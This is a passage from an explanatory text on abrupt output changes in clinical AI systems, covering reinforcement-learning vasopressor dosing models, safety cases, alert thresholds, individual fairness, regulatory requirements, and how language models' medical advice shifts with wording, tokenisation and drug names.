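An abrupt change in a recommended dose is more dangerous when the drug has a short half-life. Norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, has a half-life of seconds or minutes, so a change of dose affects the patient almost at once. A sharp drop can make blood pressure collapse, and a sharp rise can cause dangerously high pressure or an irregular heartbeat. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, an earlier paper on the same model, Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020) point out that changes in intravenous fluids are less dangerous because their half-life is hours.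 Ten minutes after a nurse stops a drug with a half-life of two minutes, only 3% of it remains. With a half-life of two hours, 94% would remain, and staff would have time to notice a mistake.

The team listed 19 possible causes of a sudden change. Many, such as a kinked tube or a nurse's arithmetic error, have nothing to do with machine learning. Five lie in the design of the model: its inputs, its rewards, the error measure used in training, its settings and its training data. Another combines a fault in the model with human error, when the model recommends a sharp change and the doctor accepts it because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's advice too readily.

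The results of such an analysis go into a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. British defence, nuclear and railway projects must have a safety case, as must health IT systems in England's National Health Service. The argument starts with a broad claim, such as "the risk from this treatment is under control", and divides it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one.

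### The sepsis model and its doses

The York team started from a published model that uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions lead to good results. At each step the model receives 47 facts about the patient, including vital signs, laboratory results and treatment so far, and chooses one of five fluid doses and one of five vasopressor doses. During training it gains 15 points if the patient is alive after 90 days and loses 15 otherwise. Smaller intermediate rewards depend on organ function and on lactate, a sign of poor circulation.

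A neural network uses these rewards to learn $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. The model recommends the action with the highest estimate, so its recommendation can jump where two actions tie for highest. The smallest and largest vasopressor doses are far apart, as this table shows. Doses are in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, and the model treats every dose in a bin as the bin's median.

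| Bin | Range of doses | Median | Difference from bin 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.786 |
| 1 | 0.002–0.079 | 0.04 | 0.746 |
| 2 | 0.08–0.2 | 0.135 | 0.651 |
| 3 | 0.201–0.449 | 0.27 | 0.516 |
| 4 | 0.45–1.005 | 0.786 | 0 |

Doctors usually consider doses above 0.5 high, and they rarely go above 1.0. Jia and colleagues therefore classed a change of more than 0.75 in one step as hazardous. They trained the model on 20,938 patients from MIMIC-III, a database of Boston intensive care records, and tested it on 2,160 others. Clinicians had made at least one hazardous change for 60 of these patients (3%), while the model recommended at least one for 756 (35%).

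### Why a model has to know the last dose

Imagine two patients who look identical to a model. One is receiving no vasopressor and the other is receiving 0.786, but the model doesn't know this. It must recommend the same dose $d$ to both, and whatever it recommends, at least one of them faces a large change:

$$\max\big(|d-0|,\ |d-0.786|\big) \ge 0.393$$

With only the five doses in the table, the best compromise is 0.27, which changes the second patient's dose by 0.516. This is the merging error from the section on encoding, except that the missing information is the patient's treatment instead of a measurement. Without the last dose as an input, a model can guarantee small changes only by responding less to the patient's condition. For example, it could avoid every change above 0.75 by never recommending the highest dose or never recommending zero, but it would then undertreat some patients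 or give the drug to people who don't need it.

Jia and colleagues made two changes to their model. They added the relative change from the previous vasopressor dose to its inputs, and they added a penalty for large changes to the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[(Q_{\text{target}} - Q)^2\big] + \lambda_1 \max(|Q| - 20,\, 0) + \lambda_2 \max(|V| - 0.75,\, 0)$$

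The first term makes the network's estimates match the rewards in the data. The second comes from the original model and discourages estimates beyond 20 points. In the third term, which is new, $V$ is the recommended vasopressor dose minus the previous one, and $\lambda_2$ sets how heavily a large change counts. A move from bin 0 to bin 4 adds $0.036\lambda_2$ to the loss, while a move from bin 1 to bin 4 adds nothing.

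The published results cover only the two changes together, so it's unclear how much each contributed. The original inputs already included "fluids and vasopressors received", so the first model may have had some information about recent doses. The new input can't replace that information, because the change in dose is zero both for a patient who stays off the drug and for one who stays at 0.786.

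Another problem is that the penalty formula, as printed, would give training almost nothing to follow. Neural networks learn by following the slope of the loss as their weights change. The recommended dose comes from a fixed list, so it stays the same under tiny changes in the weights and then jumps, which makes the slope of the penalty zero almost everywhere. The papers describe the term as a penalty on the $Q$ values themselves, so the software may work differently from the formula.

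### Did the changes make the model safe?

The modified model recommended a hazardous change for 170 of the 2,160 patients, a reduction of 77.5%. The table also includes two results from Jia and colleagues' 2020 paper, which reports 57 patients instead of 60 for the clinicians.

| | Patients with a change above 0.75 | Share of time on vasopressors | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 60 (3%) | 15% | 7.16 |
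| Original model | 756 (35%) | 38% | 10.9 |
| Modified model | 170 (8%) | 24% | 8.07 |

The safety requirement was that sudden changes should be "close to clinician practice", with no numerical limit. Jia and colleagues consider it met, but a stricter reviewer could reasonably disagree, because the modified model's rate of sudden changes is nearly three times the clinicians'.

The cut-off at 0.75 also leaves out some changes that are almost as large. A move from bin 1 to bin 4 is a change of 0.746, which doesn't count, though a doctor would probably not consider it much safer than a change of 0.786. The real change in such a move can be even larger, such as from 0.079 to 1.005, and it still doesn't count, while a change from 0 to 0.45 does. Because the penalty in training uses the same cut-off as the test, the model could improve its result by starting more of its big increases from bin 1.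 The researchers also plotted each patient's largest change and describe the new recommendations as much smoother, so the choice of starting bin is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

The rate may have fallen partly because the modified model recommends vasopressors less often. If hazardous changes had fallen only in proportion to the time on the drug, the rate would have dropped from 35% to about 22%. The fall to 8% suggests that the modified model also avoids large dose changes when it does recommend the drug.

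A more basic limit is that the evaluation never tested the model's advice on patients. At each step, the patient's recorded condition reflected the dose doctors had given, not the one the model recommended. If the model recommends 0.786 and the doctor gives nothing, the next blood pressure reading is that of an untreated patient. In real use, the model's advice would affect its next inputs, so the rate of hazardous changes could be higher or lower than 8%.

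Estimating the reward requires a second model, which predicts how patients would have responded, so those figures are also uncertain. The modified model lost about three quarters of the original model's estimated advantage over clinicians (2.83 of 3.74 points). Some of that advantage may never have been real, but the estimates give no reason to think the repair left performance intact.

A rate of zero sudden changes is not the right target either, because a patient whose blood pressure collapses may need a large dose quickly. Some of the clinicians' 60 sudden changes may have been correct. The team's list of hazards also includes a delay in giving the drug, which a penalty on large dose increases could make more likely. Their safety case covers sudden changes in detail but leaves the other vasopressor hazards for later work.

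It also cites evidence that doctors can understand the basis for the model's decisions. The researchers trained random forests to imitate the clinicians and the modified model, and found that an organ failure score was the most important input in both cases. But these forests predicted only whether a patient should get any vasopressor, so they can't show why the model would select 0.786 over 0.04.

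### A model can pass other safety tests and still jump

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) tested a related sepsis model, the AI Clinician, against four hazards, each a treatment that expert clinicians considered clearly dangerous for a patient in a particular condition. Blood pressure here is mean arterial pressure in mmHg. Central venous pressure, measured near the heart, roughly indicates how much fluid a patient has.

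| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 53.7% |
| Blood pressure above 95 | Highest vasopressor dose | 2.5% |
| Blood pressure and central venous pressure both low | No fluid | 53.8% |
| Normal blood pressure, high central venous pressure, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Highest fluid dose | 37.4% |

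Some of these decisions may have been deliberate. For example, doctors sometimes keep blood pressure high after a brain haemorrhage, and the data may include dying patients whose low blood pressure doctors chose not to treat. Across 984,269 decision points in the training data, clinicians made one of the four hazardous decisions 21,489 times. The original AI Clinician would have made 20,079. The researchers subtracted 30 points from the reward for every hazardous decision and retrained the model, which reduced the number to 18,929, 12% fewer than the clinicians made. The model's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the clinicians. The penalties account for some of that fall because they lower the rewards used in the estimate.

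None of the four hazards compares one dose with the next. If a patient's blood pressure stays between 56 and 74, none of them applies, so a model could switch the vasopressor between zero and the highest dose at every step and still pass. A model that changes doses gradually could also leave a patient with a pressure of 50 untreated. Developers need to test for both kinds of failure.

A penalty that starts at a fixed blood pressure may also create a new jump. With a limit of 55, leaving a patient untreated adds a 30-point penalty at a pressure of 54 and none at 56, which can train the model to change its advice abruptly between the two. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that medicine has no clear threshold for low blood pressure, and they repeated their comparison of the model with clinicians over a range of limits. This shows whether the comparison depends on the limit, but the model is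 still retrained using whichever limit its developers choose.

The AI Clinician's developers built it as a proof of concept and never meant hospitals to use it as it stood. Festor and colleagues want further tests in its clinical setting before it is widely adopted, including tests of how bedside staff respond to its advice.

### Alerts that switch on and off

A system that sends alerts but can't change a dose can still wear out the people who have to respond. Suppose a patient's true creatinine stays at 3.5 mg/dL and the hospital sends an alert for any reading above that level. Measurement noise and ordinary variation would put about half the readings above the threshold and half below it. With one test a day, the alert would switch on or off about three times a week even though nothing about the patient had changed.

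Alerts based on a change between two readings can have the same problem. A common definition of acute kidney injury includes any rise in creatinine of at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours. At a level of 1.0 mg/dL, ordinary variation almost never produces such a rise. At 3.5 mg/dL the variation is larger, and on the figures given earlier, about one pair of readings in eight would show such a rise in a patient whose kidneys hadn't changed. Because the threshold stays fixed as the variation grows, false alerts would be concentrated among people who already have poor kidney function.

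Festor and colleagues cite a randomised trial, *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (2021), as a warning that such systems may cause harm in some settings. Alerts made no clear difference to patients' outcomes overall, but in the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% in the group without alerts. The trial didn't establish why. The difference appeared in a subgroup, so it could be due to chance, and nothing in the result links it to alerts caused by noise.

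The danger of a bad recommendation depends on how often people accept it. Suppose the sepsis model recommends a hazardous change only once for each affected patient, and doctors accept one in ten of these recommendations. The original model would then cause about 76 sudden changes among the 2,160 test patients, compared with the 60 that clinicians had made on their own. The modified model would cause 17, or 85 if doctors accepted half of its hazardous recommendations.

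To measure this influence, Jia and colleagues designed a workflow in which the doctor writes down a dose, sees the model's recommendation, and then makes the final decision. Most advisory systems show their recommendation first, which makes it hard to tell whether the doctor would have chosen the same dose without it. A doctor might notice a jump from no drug to the highest dose, unlike the creatinine model's jump from 11.9% to 19.8%.

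### Different treatment for nearly identical people

A sudden change of dose affects one patient over time, but a jump can also separate two people who are alike in almost every respect. The law may regard that as unfair even if neither is physically harmed. *When a Small Change Makes a Big Difference* (Bambauer, Zarsky and Mayer, 2022) gives an example based on a real scoring tool from Ohio, which courts use to decide whether to hold people before trial. Two unemployed neighbours, Alex and Barbara, are arrested for the same nonviolent crime on the same day. Alex has lived in her home for seven months and Barbara for six.

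Alex and Barbara each get two points for being unemployed, and Barbara gets a third for having moved within the past six months. A total of 0 to 2 means low risk and 3 to 5 means medium risk, so Alex is rated low risk and Barbara medium. Under a Californian law that voters blocked before it took effect, Alex would generally have been released, while a court could have kept Barbara in custody. Their moves were a month apart, and that difference passes through two thresholds. The first converts the date of the move into a point, and the second converts the total into a risk category.

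Computer scientists call the opposing principle individual fairness. Dwork and colleagues formalised it in 2012 as a rule that similar people must have similar chances of each outcome. If $M(x)$ gives the probabilities of each outcome for person $x$, $D$ measures the difference between two sets of probabilities and $d$ the difference between two people, the rule is

$$D\big(M(x), M(y)\big) \le d(x,y)$$

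This rule limits the Lipschitz constant. A fixed threshold violates it whenever two people on opposite sides are close enough together. A lottery can satisfy it. If the chance of detention fell steadily from 100% for someone who moved in today to zero for someone who moved in a year ago, a month's difference would change the chance by only about 8 percentage points. But then two people with the same history could get different outcomes by luck, which many would also call unfair. The rule depends just as much on $d$, so someone has to decide whether a month at a new address is a small difference.

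Bambauer and colleagues recommend finding and investigating these jumps without assuming that all of them should be removed. Developers should remove a jump that comes from overfitting, meaning that the model has learned quirks of its training data. But if the small difference does predict behaviour, smoothing the jump away can make decisions less accurate and may be unfair to someone else. Bambauer and colleagues also think these jumps are more concerning when the decision has a major effect on someone's life.

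The same reasoning applies to the drop in bypass surgery when patients turn 80. A hospital that found this pattern in a model would have to ask whether anything relevant changes at 80 before deciding whether to keep it.

### The cliff-edge effect

Nuclear engineers use the term "cliff-edge effect", which the 2022 glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines as severely abnormal conditions that follow when a small deviation abruptly moves a facility from one state to another. The result must be severe, so a control panel that switches from green to amber at a certain temperature does not have a cliff edge unless operators who see amber do something dangerous.

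Flooding can create a cliff edge in a plant even when each part responds predictably. Water just below the top of a flood barrier does little damage, but slightly higher water can reach pumps, generators and electrical equipment at once, so the systems meant to compensate for one failure fail together. The IAEA notes in its technical guidance on nuclear plant design that cliff edges are more likely where one quantity can affect many systems simultaneously. The term "cliff edge" came into heavy use after the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi, where a tsunami flooded the emergency power supply.

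The IAEA requires designers to keep a nuclear plant far enough from the edge, where a small change in conditions would cause an abrupt change in the plant's response. Their safety analysis must show that the distance is adequate given the uncertainties. They don't have to make every response gradual, and they don't always have to locate the edge exactly. In countries with low or moderate earthquake risk, for example, engineers commonly check that shaking about 50% stronger than the design level wouldn't damage the reactor core. If the plant passes, the edge is somewhere beyond that level.

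The margin rule from the first section also applies to a model's score. It guarantees that a decision won't change if the input changes by up to a certain amount. A plant's designers can widen the margin by choosing the site and building a higher wall, but a hospital can't choose its patients, and some will always have readings near a threshold. For those patients, the hospital needs to reduce the consequences of crossing the threshold, perhaps with a second test or a doctor's review.

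If a dosing model, a deterioration score and a bed-allocation program all use a creatinine threshold of 3.5, a reading of 3.51 can change three decisions at once. Each program might still pass its own safety review, because none of the reviews covers the combined effect.

### What current rules ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and developers must guard against inputs designed to make a model fail. A failure region next to a discontinuity could violate these requirements, but the article doesn't mention discontinuities or input encodings, and it sets no limit on how much an output may change between similar inputs.

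Those duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they were postponed by the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as emergency patient triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that were already subject to certain EU safety laws.

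In draft guidance published in January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices to describe a model's inputs, outputs and features, and to report performance for relevant groups of patients. A reviewer could therefore discover that a device sorts creatinine into bins. But performance figures for whole groups can look good even when two patients on either side of a bin edge get very different results, and the draft sets no limit on such differences.

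AMLAS, from the University of York, is a method for building a safety case for a machine learning component. Developers start from the hazards of the whole system, derive safety requirements for the model, and collect evidence at each stage from data management to deployment. The requirements must cover robustness as well as performance. Festor and colleagues applied parts of AMLAS to the AI Clinician but left out data management and field testing. AMLAS doesn't treat jumps in output separately, so whether anyone tests for them depends on the hazard analysis. The team that listed a sudden change of dose as a hazard found the problem in its model, but testing for the four hazards in the AI Clinician study wouldn't have revealed it.

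The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closest to addressing jumps. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which is non-binding guidance, calls a learning algorithm stable if slightly different training data produce a similar model, and a trained model stable if small input disturbances, such as sensor noise, have only a small effect on its output. EASA expects developers to verify the trained model's stability across its intended operating conditions, which would expose both jumps and steep regions. The paper also covers data preparation and feature construction, so encodings fall within its scope.

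A stability test still needs engineering judgement. A collision-avoidance system has to switch from "climb" to "descend" at some point as the other aircraft's position changes, and a test that treated every abrupt change as a fault would reject a correct switch. Developers also have to decide how small a disturbance to test and how large a response to allow, as Jia and colleagues did when they set their limit for the sepsis model.

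## Do language models change their advice when the same case is written differently?

A stability test starts from a small change in the input. For a blood test, the instrument's precision sets the size of that change. A language model such as GPT-5.4 receives a patient's case as text, which has no natural unit for a small change. Removing one character from a note can leave its meaning intact or turn a creatinine of 3.5 into 35.

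### How text becomes numbers

A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary of words, word fragments, digits and punctuation marks. The most common method builds the vocabulary by repeatedly merging pairs of characters or fragments that often occur together, so a common word becomes one token and a rare word becomes several. The network converts each token into a long list of numbers and uses these lists to compute the probability of every possible next token.

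A language model can give unrelated answers to two texts that mean the same thing. Strictly speaking, this isn't a discontinuity, because no text lies halfway between two tokens. A program can't have a discontinuity in a whole-number input for the same reason. The number of changed characters doesn't measure how close two texts are in meaning. Changing "mg" to "mcg" adds one letter and divides a dose by 1,000, whereas changing "heart attack" to "myocardial infarction" replaces most of the letters and keeps the same diagnosis.

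Numbers show the problem most clearly. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes two common schemes. Qwen and early Llama models give each digit its own token, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's latest open models have a token for every number of one to three digits. Here is one creatinine result in six forms:

| Written form | One token per digit | Up to three digits per token |
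|---|---|---|
| 3.5 mg/dL | `3` `.` `5` | `3` `.` `5` |
| 3.50 mg/dL | `3` `.` `5` `0` | `3` `.` `50` |
| 3,5 mg/dL (decimal comma) | `3` `,` `5` | `3` `,` `5` |
| 35 mg/L | `3` `5` | `35` |
| 309 µmol/L | `3` `0` `9` | `309` |
| 0.309 mmol/L | `0` `.` `3` `0` `9` | `0` `.` `309` |

With the three-digit scheme, the numbers 3.49, 3.5 and 3.50 end in the tokens 49, 5 and 50. The model has to learn from examples that, after a decimal point, 5 is more than 49, and that 309 in one unit is no higher than 3.5 in another.

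Llama 3.1 splits longer numbers into groups of three digits from the left, according to *IGC* (2025), a paper on building a calculator into a language model. A platelet count of 99000 becomes 990 and 00, while 100000 becomes 100 and 000. The counts differ by 1%, but the first token falls from 990 to 100. Writing them as 99,000 and 100,000 lines the groups up with the thousands.

Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, used commas in this way on arithmetic problems and found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did much better. Without commas, the models' errors followed regular patterns, so the grouping of digits seems to have disrupted a systematic calculation rather than added random noise. Those models are old, but *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls number tokenisation a persistent bottleneck. One alternative it covers, xVal, feeds the size of a number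 into the network as a continuous quantity, which would make 3.49 and 3.51 nearly identical inputs when the surrounding words are the same. This evidence concerns arithmetic, though, so it doesn't show how often the format of a laboratory value changes clinical advice.

### Drug names

A language model usually splits a rare drug name into several tokens, and a misspelling produces different ones. A writer who leaves the second "r" out of "propranolol" still means the same drug, but only two letters separate quinine, a malaria drug, from quinidine, a heart drug. *Detecting Misspelled Drug Names Using Transformer-Based Language Models* compares two models that flag misspelled names in medication records. The one that also used individual characters caught 78.0% of the misspellings, compared with 71.8% for the other, but raised slightly more false alarms.

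Many generic drug names end in a fragment that marks the drug's class, such as "-olol" for beta blockers. A model can use this ending to guess what a drug does without knowing anything else about it. Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) reports tests of Olmo 3, a model with public training data. For 51–59% of the drugs, the model showed little sign of drug-specific knowledge, and for another 12–18% its answers seemed to depend on the ending. Guessing from the ending will often give the right answer, but it fails when a patient writes "Tenormin", a brand name for atenolol that lacks the ending.

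Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, swapped brand and generic names in two sets of medical exam questions. They used a list that pairs the names of 550 common drugs, according to *When helpfulness backfires*. Performance fell by 1% to 10%. They suggest that the models may have seen the exam questions during training. If so, part of the fall came from models failing to recall memorised answers, not from misreading drug names. Either way, the original scores overstated how well the models would handle a patient's own words.

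A model should sometimes respond to how someone writes. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of mental health advice, the brand name Zoloft appeared in 16.5% of replies that mentioned sertraline when a clinician asked, and in 35.3% when a patient asked. The comparison was exploratory, but two other drugs showed the same pattern. Patients may find the brand name easier to recognise, and using it doesn't change the treatment.

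### Three reasons an answer can change

Suppose a model tells a patient to see a doctor, but recommends rest at home after someone corrects a typing error in the patient's message. The new wording may have changed the advice. The correction may also have altered a medical fact, in which case the new advice could be right. Or the model might have recommended rest if it had been run again on the original message.

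This run-to-run variation comes partly from deliberate randomness. The model computes a score $z_i$ for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. $T$ is the temperature. If only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1, a temperature of 0.7 gives them probabilities of 81% and 19%. Lower temperatures make the higher-scoring token more likely, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the token with the highest score.

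That doesn't always produce the same answer when a company runs the model on shared servers, although it should. *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support* (Yeh, Lin and colleagues, 2026) attributes the variation to batching and rounding. The servers process several users' requests together, which can change the order in which they add numbers, and rounding makes a sum depend on that order. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each result rounds back down. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. If two tokens are nearly tied, such a tiny difference can reverse their ranking, and the rest of the answer then builds on a different word.

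A fair test of wording has to allow for this variation. Let $p$ be the probability that the model recommends a doctor's visit for the original text, and $q$ the probability for the reworded text. If a tester runs each version once, the answers differ with probability

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.6$, the answers to the two versions differ 44% of the time. But two runs of the original text would differ 32% of the time, so the rewording adds only 12 percentage points. Subtracting this baseline can hide an effect. If the rewording makes the model give the same answer every time, so that $q = 1$, the two versions differ only 20% of the time, less often than two runs of the original. Estimating $p$ and $q$ separately avoids this problem but takes many runs of each case.

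### Typing errors, spacing and tone

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, subtracted a baseline of this kind. They altered 61 questions about cancer and 147 posts from a medical forum on Reddit in nine ways, leaving out conditions tied to one gender. They gave the versions to four models: GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. Each model answered three times at a temperature of 0.7. The smaller Llama 3 model then labelled all the replies, including its own, for whether they recommended managing at home, seeing a clinician or using further resources such as a test.

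The table shows how much more often the advice changed after an edit than between repeated runs of the original, in percentage points.

| Edit | Manage at home | See a clinician | Further resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
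| All lower case | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

The colourful and uncertain versions had the largest effects, but these are also the hardest to interpret. A language model wrote those versions, and dramatic language can make a symptom sound worse, so some of the changes in advice may be reasonable. Extra spaces and lower-case letters don't change the symptoms described, but they changed the advice on managing at home about 6 points more often than repetition did. Their effect on the advice about further resources was smaller, and for extra spaces it was within the margin of error.

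Gourabathina and colleagues also checked the advice against clinicians' answers where they had them. Models wrongly switched to recommending care at home 5.9 percentage points more often when the case was written in colourful language, and 1.8 points more often when it contained typing errors. When extra spaces were added, errors were about 7% more common for female patients than for male patients. Overall accuracy didn't change, so a test that measured only accuracy would have missed the shift towards less care.

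In a second experiment, on 1,333 cases that included simulated conversations, diagnostic accuracy did fall, by about 7 points on average. When the models received the case as a single description, accuracy fell by 8.7 points with extra spaces, 7.0 with typing errors and 7.7 with a swapped gender. These effects are oddly similar for such different edits, so something else common to all the edited runs may account for part of the fall. Gourabathina and colleagues claim only that the models' responses change, not that a particular edit reliably shifts them in one direction.

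### Rewordings that keep the meaning

Researchers need to know that two texts are equivalent before they count a changed answer as a model's error. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), which gives the same altered cases to clinicians and models, warns that some versions may hide or play down clinical information. Automatic similarity measures are a weak safeguard because they can rate "has chest pain" and "denies chest pain" as similar.

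Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, used a stricter check. They generated ten rewordings of each of 200 medical questions and kept a rewording only if at least two of three specialised models judged that it and the original question implied each other. Of the 2,000 rewordings, 1,776 passed, and 1,761 remained after two language models and a clinician reviewed them.

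Their main measure is the share of a question's rewordings $V(x)$ for which the model $f$ changes its answer:

$$\text{MVS}(x) = \frac{1}{|V(x)|}\sum_{x' \in V(x)} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x) \ne f(x')\big]$$

They also record whether the answer is right for some versions and wrong for others. If one rewording in nine turns a correct answer into a wrong one, the first measure is only 11%, but the question counts as unstable on the second. A model can score perfectly on both measures even if all its answers are wrong.

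Alkaeed and colleagues read each model's probabilities for the five answer options directly, which removes run-to-run variation. They tested 16 open models with up to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Extra medical training didn't reliably make models more stable. Confidence wasn't a good warning that an answer would change, because changes in confidence were only weakly related to changes in the answer. On one of the two question sets, a small Qwen model averaged 90% confidence but got 40% of the original questions right.

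Even the order of the facts can affect a model's performance, though it doesn't change the patient's condition. Alkaeed and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hager and colleagues, who gave 2,400 real hospital cases to versions of Llama 2. Performance varied by 5–18% with the order of the information and by 8–50% with the phrasing. Llama 2 is several generations old, and newer models may handle order better.

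Patients also describe an illness differently from doctors. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a language model retell 1,000 exam cases in the voices of a clinician, a patient under financial and work pressure, and a patient who talks about family and tradition and uses bodily metaphors. Three physicians checked 300 of the retellings and found no missing or altered facts. Twelve open models then chose a diagnosis or other answer for each version. Their average accuracy was 63.5% with the clinician's voice, 54.6% with the voice of the patient under financial and work pressure, and 53.1% with the other patient's voice.

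In one case, a patient with frontotemporal dementia says they do not see phantoms or spirits. The clinical version says "no hallucinations". Eight of 11 models chose the right diagnosis from the clinical version. With the patient's version, eight chose Lewy body dementia, which often causes hallucinations, apparently because they treated the denial as a symptom.

The patients' versions were more than twice as long and often added details such as a home remedy, so voice wasn't the only difference. Singh and colleagues tested several other explanations. In 84 of the retellings with financial pressure, the generator had appended the complete original case, and accuracy was still 6.8 points lower than with the clinician's voice. Missing facts can't explain that difference, though the extra text might. Telling the models to ignore the patient's manner of speaking closed only 14% of the accuracy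 gap between the two voices. Having each model rewrite the patient's account as a clinical note and then answer from the note closed about half of it. The models could evidently use some of the facts better in clinical form, but they also invented plausible details while rewriting.

These 12 models had at most 24 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading systems have. The larger ones were more accurate but no less sensitive to voice. Evidence on stronger models is mixed. *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 180 cases in English and French, and two physicians scored the answers out of 18. Four models scored higher in English, by 0.37 to 0.91 points on average. The fifth, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, showed no overall difference.

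But *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* found that all the models it tested, including o3, were easy to mislead. It used a program to add distractions, misleading hints or physiologically impossible details to medical cases. Because the program searched for edits that would cause failure, the result shows that such edits exist, but not how often patients would write them. Adding an impossible detail also changes the case itself, so it doesn't test wording alone.

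### Kidney drugs where the guidelines stop

Yeh and colleagues varied the patient while keeping the format of the text fixed. They wrote 100 synthetic cases of chronic kidney disease and asked four models which kidney-protecting drugs were missing from each patient's prescriptions. Seventy-five patients were missing one or two drugs, 105 in total, and the other 25 were missing none. Each model received every case three times at temperature 0.

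The cases covered a wide range of eGFR, an estimate of how much blood the kidneys filter. A healthy young adult has an eGFR of around 100, and a level below 15 means kidney failure. The instructions to the models included thresholds for prescribing two of the drug types, SGLT2 inhibitors and finerenone. The third type was RAS inhibitors, which lower blood pressure and reduce protein loss through the kidneys. For these, the only instruction was that they were suitable for patients with a certain level of albumin, a protein, in the urine.

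The 2024 guideline from KDIGO, an international kidney disease organisation, recommends starting RAS inhibitors only at an eGFR of 15 or above. Below 15, it neither recommends nor discourages starting them. Yeh and colleagues made their own rule for that range and didn't tell the models about it. The rule counted the drug as missing if the patient had albumin in the urine, potassium no higher than 5.5 and no recorded reason to avoid the drug.

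| Missing drugs detected | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.1 Fast | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGLT2 inhibitor (36 cases) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Finerenone (34 cases) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| RAS inhibitor, eGFR 15 or above (15 cases) | 100% | 93% | 100% | 93% |
| RAS inhibitor, eGFR below 15 (20 cases) | 55% | 10% | 85% | 10% |
| – not on dialysis (11 cases) | 11 | 1 | 11 | 2 |
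| – on dialysis (9 cases) | 0 | 1 | 6 | 0 |

The near-perfect results for the first two drugs mainly show that the models followed explicit instructions. The large differences appear below 15, where the guideline gives no answer. When Yeh and colleagues left out the 20 cases below 15, every model found at least 96.5% of the missing drugs. They stress that low adherence to their rule doesn't mean lower safety, because a model that withholds a drug may be sensibly cautious. RAS inhibitors, for example, can raise potassium to dangerous levels.

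All 48 replies that didn't recommend the drug below 15 gave a reason, so the models hadn't simply overlooked it. In 29 replies, the reason was that the patient was already on dialysis, so protecting the kidneys was no longer a clear goal. The other 19, all from Gemini and DeepSeek, cited risks such as high potassium or sudden kidney injury. GPT-5.4 recommended the drug for every patient except those on dialysis. Its advice changed because the patient's situation had changed, and that change is medically defensible.

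In two replies, DeepSeek justified its advice by citing a KDIGO recommendation to stop or avoid the drug when dialysis begins, but the guideline contains no such recommendation. Across all 100 cases, DeepSeek made factual errors about drugs in 18, Grok in nine, Gemini in two and GPT-5.4 in none. Yeh and colleagues advise caution about GPT-5.4's result because it had also drafted the scores that the researchers reviewed.

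They describe the effect of eGFR as graded, but GPT-5.4's results also fit a yes-or-no rule about dialysis with no separate effect of eGFR. They base their description on the share of missing RAS inhibitors that three of the models found, which rose steadily as the group widened from patients with an eGFR below 10 to those below 25. For GPT-5.4 it rose from 0 of 9 to 18 of 27. But GPT-5.4 missed only nine RAS inhibitors in the whole study, all in dialysis patients, so its share rose because the wider groups added patients who weren't on dialysis.

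For Gemini and DeepSeek, detection rose from 10% at an eGFR below 15 to 93% at 15 or above, which could be a jump, a steep region or a gradual change. Telling these apart would require nearly identical cases, such as the same patient with an eGFR of 14 and then 16, because the patients in this study also differed in potassium and dialysis status. The 10% figure is also uncertain. It comes from two detections in 20 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 30%. Yeh and colleagues recommend reporting results near such boundaries separately, a method the next section covers.

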